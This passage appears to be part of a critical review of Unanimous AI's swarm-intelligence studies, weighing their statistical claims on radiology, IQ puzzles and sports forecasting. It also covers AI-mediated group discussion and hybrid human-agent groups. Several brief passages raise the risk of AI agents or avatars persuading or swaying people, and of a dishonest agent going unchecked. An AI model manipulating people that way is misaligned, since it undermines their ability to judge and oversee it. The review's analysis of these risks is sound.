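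In the X-ray study, Patel and colleagues also compared the swarm with a stronger baseline than a vote, the average of the probabilities that the radiologists had given individually. They measured how well each method ranked patients with pneumonia above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The swarm scored 0.868, only slightly above the average's 0.853. CheXMax, a retrained version of CheXNet, scored 0.938, and its 82% accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the swarm's 84%. Better training data had brought the software level with the swarm in accuracy and ahead of it in ranking patients. The best accuracy, about 91%, came from using CheXMax for most of the X-rays and the swarm for those where CheXMax's confidence was low.

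### What a gain of 14 IQ points means

Willcox and Rosenberg reported that swarming raised their groups' IQ by 14 points. The calculation rests on very little data, so it is weak support for the talk's claim about intelligence. Five groups each answered six questions, which gives 30 group answers for each method. Voting produced 17 correct answers and swarming produced 23, a difference of six.

To turn scores into IQ points, the authors used the 41 individuals in their own sample, who averaged 3.22 correct answers with a standard deviation of 1.51. The usual formula sets the average at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points:

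IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − 3.22) / 1.51

The average swarm got 4.6 questions right, equivalent to an IQ of 114. Each additional correct answer adds about ten IQ points. This score compares the swarms with a few dozen online workers on six puzzles, not with the general population on a full test. The authors again counted tied votes as errors, but this time gave no second figure with partial credit. The Cal Poly results show that the scoring of ties can make a substantial difference.

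Askay and colleagues made a different argument for a general gain in intelligence. They suggested that swarms would do well at many kinds of task, because earlier research had found that teams whose members are good at reading emotions tend to. But that research concerned the members' own abilities. Answering an emotion test through a shared puck may raise the team's score without making any member better at reading emotions afterwards.

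These studies also share a weakness with the shared-bonus experiment, because people judged the questions alone before judging them as a swarm. Askay and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement might have come from people remembering the photographs, which they had seen one to three weeks earlier. None of the researchers had a group vote a second time, which would have separated the effect of swarming from the effect of seeing the questions again.

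### An outside test and the effect of social influence

The most useful check comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues (2022) used the company's software in *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, but none of them lists the company as an affiliation. Three experienced radiologists examined 36 knee scans for damage to the meniscus, a piece of cartilage, first alone and then, at least 15 days later, as a swarm. The researchers could check these judgments against the findings of surgeons who had examined all the knees from the inside.

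The majority vote found all 21 damaged knees but recognised only 2 of the 15 undamaged ones. The swarm recognised 8 of the undamaged knees and missed 2 of the damaged ones. Overall, the swarm gave 27 correct answers and the vote gave 23. Five trainee radiologists showed the same pattern, with 25 correct as a swarm and 21 by vote. When three of the trainees went through the scans a third time as a smaller swarm, they got 24 right. There is therefore no sign that practice alone raised the scores, although a difference of one scan proves little. The samples are small, but the results point in the same direction as the company's own studies.

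Letting people influence each other can also make a crowd less accurate. Averaging works when people's errors partly cancel out, but people who copy each other start to make the same errors. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Lorenz and colleagues (2011) among others, and add that the effect depends on how the communication network is arranged (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017). Askay and colleagues hid the other members' magnets to discourage conformity, reasoning that the puck moves more slowly and gives people time to think. Participants in the knee study were anonymous, so a junior doctor could not defer to a senior one. These measures reduce the influence of rank and individual opinions, but people can still follow the puck.

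Following does not seem to have done much harm on the tasks researchers have tested. If members had simply joined whichever answer was ahead at the start, the swarm would have scored about as well as the vote, but it scored better. A plausible explanation is that unsure members give way while confident ones, who are more often right, keep pulling. If so, a vote weighted by confidence might achieve much of the same gain without a puck. Shah and colleagues tried a crude version by taking the answer of whichever radiologist felt most confident. Among the experienced radiologists, this gave 25 correct answers, halfway between the vote and the swarm. Among the five trainees, it gave 21, no better than the vote and four fewer than their swarm.

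## From steering a puck to conversation through AI agents, 2023 to 2026

In a 2023 essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg wrote that building a collective superintelligence had "seemed out of reach" because earlier methods "only worked for narrowly defined problems", a limit that the accounts of his talk do not mention. People steering a puck could not explain their reasons or raise a new idea. He argued that a true human superintelligence would have to use language.

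Large groups are bad at conversation, however. In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) puts the ideal size for a discussion at four to seven people. As a group grows, each member gets less time to speak and waits longer to reply, and beyond ten or twelve people the discussion turns into a series of monologues. His solution is Conversational Swarm Intelligence, which the company now sells as Hyperchat AI and runs on a platform called Thinkscape.

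This time the model is a school of fish, in which each fish senses its nearest neighbours' movements through an organ called the lateral line. Because these neighbourhoods overlap, a change of direction can spread through thousands of fish. People cannot follow two conversations at once, so Thinkscape uses AI agents to link the groups.

### How a conversational swarm reaches an answer

Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, give the fullest description of the process:

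1. Thinkscape divides the participants at random into small groups, each with its own chat room.
2. An AI agent in each room follows the discussion and distils the main points. Each point consists of a proposed answer, reasons for or against it, and an estimate of how strongly people hold the view.
3. A matching program decides which points to send where. It sends a room only points that are new to it, and favours those that most challenge the room's prevailing opinion.
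4. The agent in the receiving room puts the point to the group in ordinary conversation, and people there take it up or argue against it.
5. Throughout the session, a language model estimates from each person's messages which answer they support and how firmly. The software combines these estimates, and the final balance of support determines the group's answer.

This removes some of UNU's limits. Participants can suggest answers as they talk, and arguments spread as well as preferences. A forceful or senior person can directly sway only one small group. The system also records the reasons behind a decision, which a puck's movement does not show.

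But AI now plays a much larger part in the decision. People pulled the puck themselves on UNU, whereas on Thinkscape a language model infers what they believe and gives more weight to those who sound certain and argue convincingly. Participants can watch a live chart of the estimated support and object to it in the chat, but they do not cast a final vote. Software also selects which arguments pass between rooms, and the agents word them. Rosenberg stresses that these agents add no information of their own, but people who wanted protection from a hostile machine would still be relying on AI for everything they heard from the other rooms.

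### A group IQ of 128

In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), about 240 people discussed how many gumballs were in a photographed jar. Their answer was 12% off, compared with 25% for the average of their separate guesses and 42% for OpenAI's GPT-4. They judged only one jar, so the result is weak evidence that conversation reliably beats averaging.

*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) reported a more demanding test, using Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern. Thirty-five people working alone got 45.7% right on average. Groups of about 35 other people, divided into seven rooms of five, discussed each puzzle for up to four minutes and got 80.5% right.

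The researchers also simulated a vote. They drew people at random from the 35 who had worked alone, sorted them into six small groups and took the most popular answer in each. The most common of those six answers counted as the crowd's. Over 10,000 repetitions, this method got 64.1% right.

The individual scores had a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. Setting their average at an IQ of 100, the usual formula gives:

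Simulated vote: 100 + 15 × (64.1 − 45.7) / 18.6 ≈ 115

Conversation: 100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 ≈ 128

The individual baseline came from other people, so nobody in the conversational groups had already seen the puzzles. Such prior exposure was a weakness of the company's earlier studies. The comparison assumes that both sets of people were equally able, which is plausible because they came from the same commercial provider. Like the company's earlier IQ result, the score is relative only to a few dozen paid online participants.

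Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the 28-point gain is double the 14 points the company reported for Swarm AI in 2019, and conclude that conversation is a valuable advance. But the 2019 groups had only six to ten members, and larger groups also gain more from voting. By the same formula, voting added about 2 points in 2019, with ties counted as errors, and 15 in 2024. Swarming added about 12 more points in 2019 and 13 in 2024. So nearly all of the improvement could come from the larger groups.

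Still, a 13-point lead over a vote is some of the company's best evidence. Puzzles suit conversation because one person who spots the rule can explain it to the others, who can then check it. In one session a wrong answer had the most support at first, and the correct one pulled ahead for good only after 106 seconds. The groups' advantage was also largest on the harder half of the test, where people working alone got 29.5% right and the groups got 70.1%.

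It is less clear how much of this the AI agents contributed. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites earlier research in which people discussed questions in small, separate groups, with no agents carrying points between them. Averaging the groups' answers gave better estimates than averaging a large crowd's independent answers. Seven unconnected rooms might therefore have done nearly as well on the puzzles, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not test this.

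### Baseball and basketball

The company then returned to sport. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), groups of 20 to 25 fans discussed 59 baseball games for about five minutes each. The researchers classed 27 forecasts as high-confidence because the group expected a win by at least 1.5 runs. Of these, 78% were correct, while the betting odds implied 57%. Of the other 32, 41% were correct, below the 53% the odds implied.

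Across all 59 games, the groups got about 34 right, or 58%, which is only slightly better than the roughly 55% the bookmakers' odds implied. The 1.5-run threshold comes from a standard betting line, so it is not arbitrary, and the high-confidence result may reflect real skill.

In the 2026 study, Rosenberg and colleagues had groups of 25 to 30 fans forecast 56 professional basketball games against the point spread. They set aside six forecasts as toss-ups because support was almost evenly split. The groups got 31 of the remaining 50 right, or 62%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time (p = .059), so the result just misses the conventional .05 threshold, even on a one-sided test. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 75%, which includes both the 50% expected from guessing and a success rate no professional gambler could sustain.

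The researchers then removed the 12 games in which participants had typed least. The groups had gone 5–7 on those games, so the record improved to 26–12, or 68% (p = .017). The company's claim of a statistically significant lead over the bookmakers depends on this step. Rosenberg and colleagues give no reason for removing a quarter of the games instead of a tenth or a half. Anyone who can choose among several filters has a good chance of finding one that removes more losses than wins, and the p-value does not account for that choice.

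They take the difference as a sign that lively debate produces accuracy. But Fisher's exact test comparing the 12 quiet games with the other 38 gives a p-value of about .17, so chance could easily explain the gap. The baseball results are also inconclusive. Groups that exchanged more messages than average got about 18 of 29 games right, and quieter groups got 16 of 30. On low-confidence forecasts, the livelier groups did worse. The company could test the idea properly by applying the same cut-off to a new season, since it knows how much people have typed before each game begins.

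The filter also affects the comparison with Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the groups' 68% accuracy on the 38 livelier games with Polymarket's 54.8% on all 50, and reported p = .062. If both are scored on all 50 games, the groups' lead shrinks to about four games, and the same kind of test gives a p-value of roughly .19. In its press release *New Study* (2026), Unanimous AI used the fairer figures of 62% and 55%, but announced that its teams "outperform Polymarket" without giving a p-value.

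As in the football study, the researchers do not report a majority-vote result, although every fan made a private forecast before the discussion. The regular participants averaged 52% on their own.

### An open-ended task

Rosenberg wanted to move beyond narrow problems like forecasting a winner, and a brainstorming experiment came closer to that aim. In *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked two groups of about 75 people to imagine that their company had too many traffic cones or toilet plungers and to find new uses for them. Each group spent 12 minutes on one object in Thinkscape and 12 minutes on the other in a single large chat room, with the order reversed between the groups.

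In 147 surveys, 75% of participants preferred Thinkscape overall, majorities found it more productive and more collaborative, and over 80% felt "more heard". This is good evidence that people prefer talking in small rooms to competing with 74 others for attention. But nobody scored the ideas, so the experiment does not show that Thinkscape produced better ones.

### From human swarms to hybrid groups

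The agents in these studies only carried people's points from room to room. The company has since added agents that supply information of their own. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested one called Scout in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*. Scout follows a discussion, looks for gaps in what the group knows, searches the internet and tells the group what it finds.

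Groups of four or five baseball fans discussed 34 games in August, and Scout took part in half the groups. Groups with Scout predicted the winner correctly 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it (p = .050). Their average error, which also took account of the winning margin, was 25% lower (p = .006). Scout made no significant difference to predictions of how many runs the teams would score. The paper suggests that fans who were mostly guessing could not use the extra facts.

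This is one of the company's better-designed experiments because it assigned Scout to rooms at random. But several rooms forecast the same games. Scout also made no forecasts by itself, so the study shows that people can benefit from an AI researcher, but not that the AI benefits from having people in the group.

This second question is central to Rosenberg's new aim. In the 2025 chapter, he hopes for mixed groups that are more intelligent than every participant, "both human and AI". He also argues that a group should outperform all its members, not just the median one. The IQ groups came closest to this, scoring higher on average than any of the 35 people who worked alone. The basketball groups beat 36 of the 43 regular participants. In a 2024 fantasy baseball contest, groups of 25 with AI agents supplying statistics reached only the 73rd percentile.

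On 13 July 2026, Unanimous AI (2026) announced its fortieth patent and cited the 2017 talk to explain its founding goal, a safer route to superintelligence. The talk had proposed a swarm of people as that route, but the company now described a "hybrid superintelligence" in which people deliberate with AI agents while human values "remain central to decision-making". Rosenberg had already named "a hybrid collective superintelligence" as the goal in the VentureBeat article *I asked an AI swarm to fill out a March Madness bracket*.

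The reason for building human swarms has also shifted. In the talk, Rosenberg warned of an alien mind that would put its own interests first. The 2025 chapter describes the risk that managers will hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems know more and analyse better. This concern is more practical, and meetings that keep people involved could help address it. The US Air Force has given the company a contract to build Hyperchat AI into Microsoft Teams. Thinkscape, though, holds at most 250 people, far short of the billions of connected brains Rosenberg once imagined.

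The change weakens the old argument that a swarm is aligned because it consists of people. In the Scout experiment, the agent wrote 18% of the messages in its rooms. Rosenberg answers that an agent's contribution spreads only if people find it worthwhile, so people stay in control. This works as long as people can judge the agents' contributions, which becomes harder as the agents' knowledge surpasses their own.

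### The "AI denialism" essay

In late 2025 Rosenberg published an essay, in slightly different versions at Big Think and VentureBeat, warning that AI will soon read people's emotions better than people can and use this to persuade them. He wrote that friendly artificial faces will make the influence hard to resist. Yet his chapter from the same year proposes animated avatars that would join video meetings and speak as members of the group. His company's agents may be honest, but if people are as easily swayed by friendly avatars as he warns, their judgement is a poor safeguard against a dishonest agent.

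The essay mainly argues that the public is in denial about AI. Rosenberg objected to commentators who call AI a bubble and its output "slop". He compared this attitude to the first stage of grief, a defence against the prospect that "we humans may soon lose cognitive supremacy". The VentureBeat version warns that denial will leave people less prepared but, unlike the talk, does not mention swarms.

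Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Discovery Institute, replied in Mind Matters with *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He accused Rosenberg of "poisoning the well" by treating disagreement as a psychological problem, and noted that Rosenberg's essay names none of the supposed denialists. Both criticisms are fair. Someone who calls AI a bubble out of fear may still be right about share prices. But Stevens mainly objects to the label and does little to rebut Rosenberg's claim that AI is advancing quickly, a claim that events in 2026 supported.

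### Groups of AI agents

Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for a single agent. No human swarm has attempted anything comparable. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, having so many agents may have helped more in carrying out the idea than in finding it.

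AI models can also gain from conversation, much as Rosenberg says people do. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room and asked them to reach a consensus. The tasks included estimating the number of disks in a jar, reviewing research papers and forecasting 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup. On each task, the answers the models agreed on were more accurate than the average of their separate answers. The accuracy of their World Cup forecasts was statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's, although the models could not search the internet and their training data was at least ten months old when the tournament began.

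In the same experiments, discussion among three copies of one model brought no improvement over averaging. This is mildly encouraging for Rosenberg, because people naturally differ from one another. But on all three of those tasks, the best single model did better alone than the mixed group did, so the group was not a superintelligence by Rosenberg's standard of outperforming every member. A mixed group is still useful when nobody knows which model is best, since that changed with the task.

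In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding AI agents mostly increases speed. More agents can solve many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. As a sign of diminishing returns, he cites OpenAI, whose researchers each used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Naam accepts that the evidence is thin and says he will revise his view as more arrives.

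If he is right, Rosenberg has less reason to fear a runaway collective of machines, but speed alone would be a serious advantage. Individual AI systems are also improving at forecasting, the task Unanimous AI tests most often. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes developers who say their AI forecasters have beaten prediction markets and the stock market, and it accepts their claims.

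Diminishing returns could limit human swarms too. Rosenberg has long expected larger swarms to bring far greater gains. The company's conversational studies used groups of four to about 240 people, but the small groups forecast baseball and the largest estimated a number of gumballs, so it is hard to tell from them how much a group gains from adding people.
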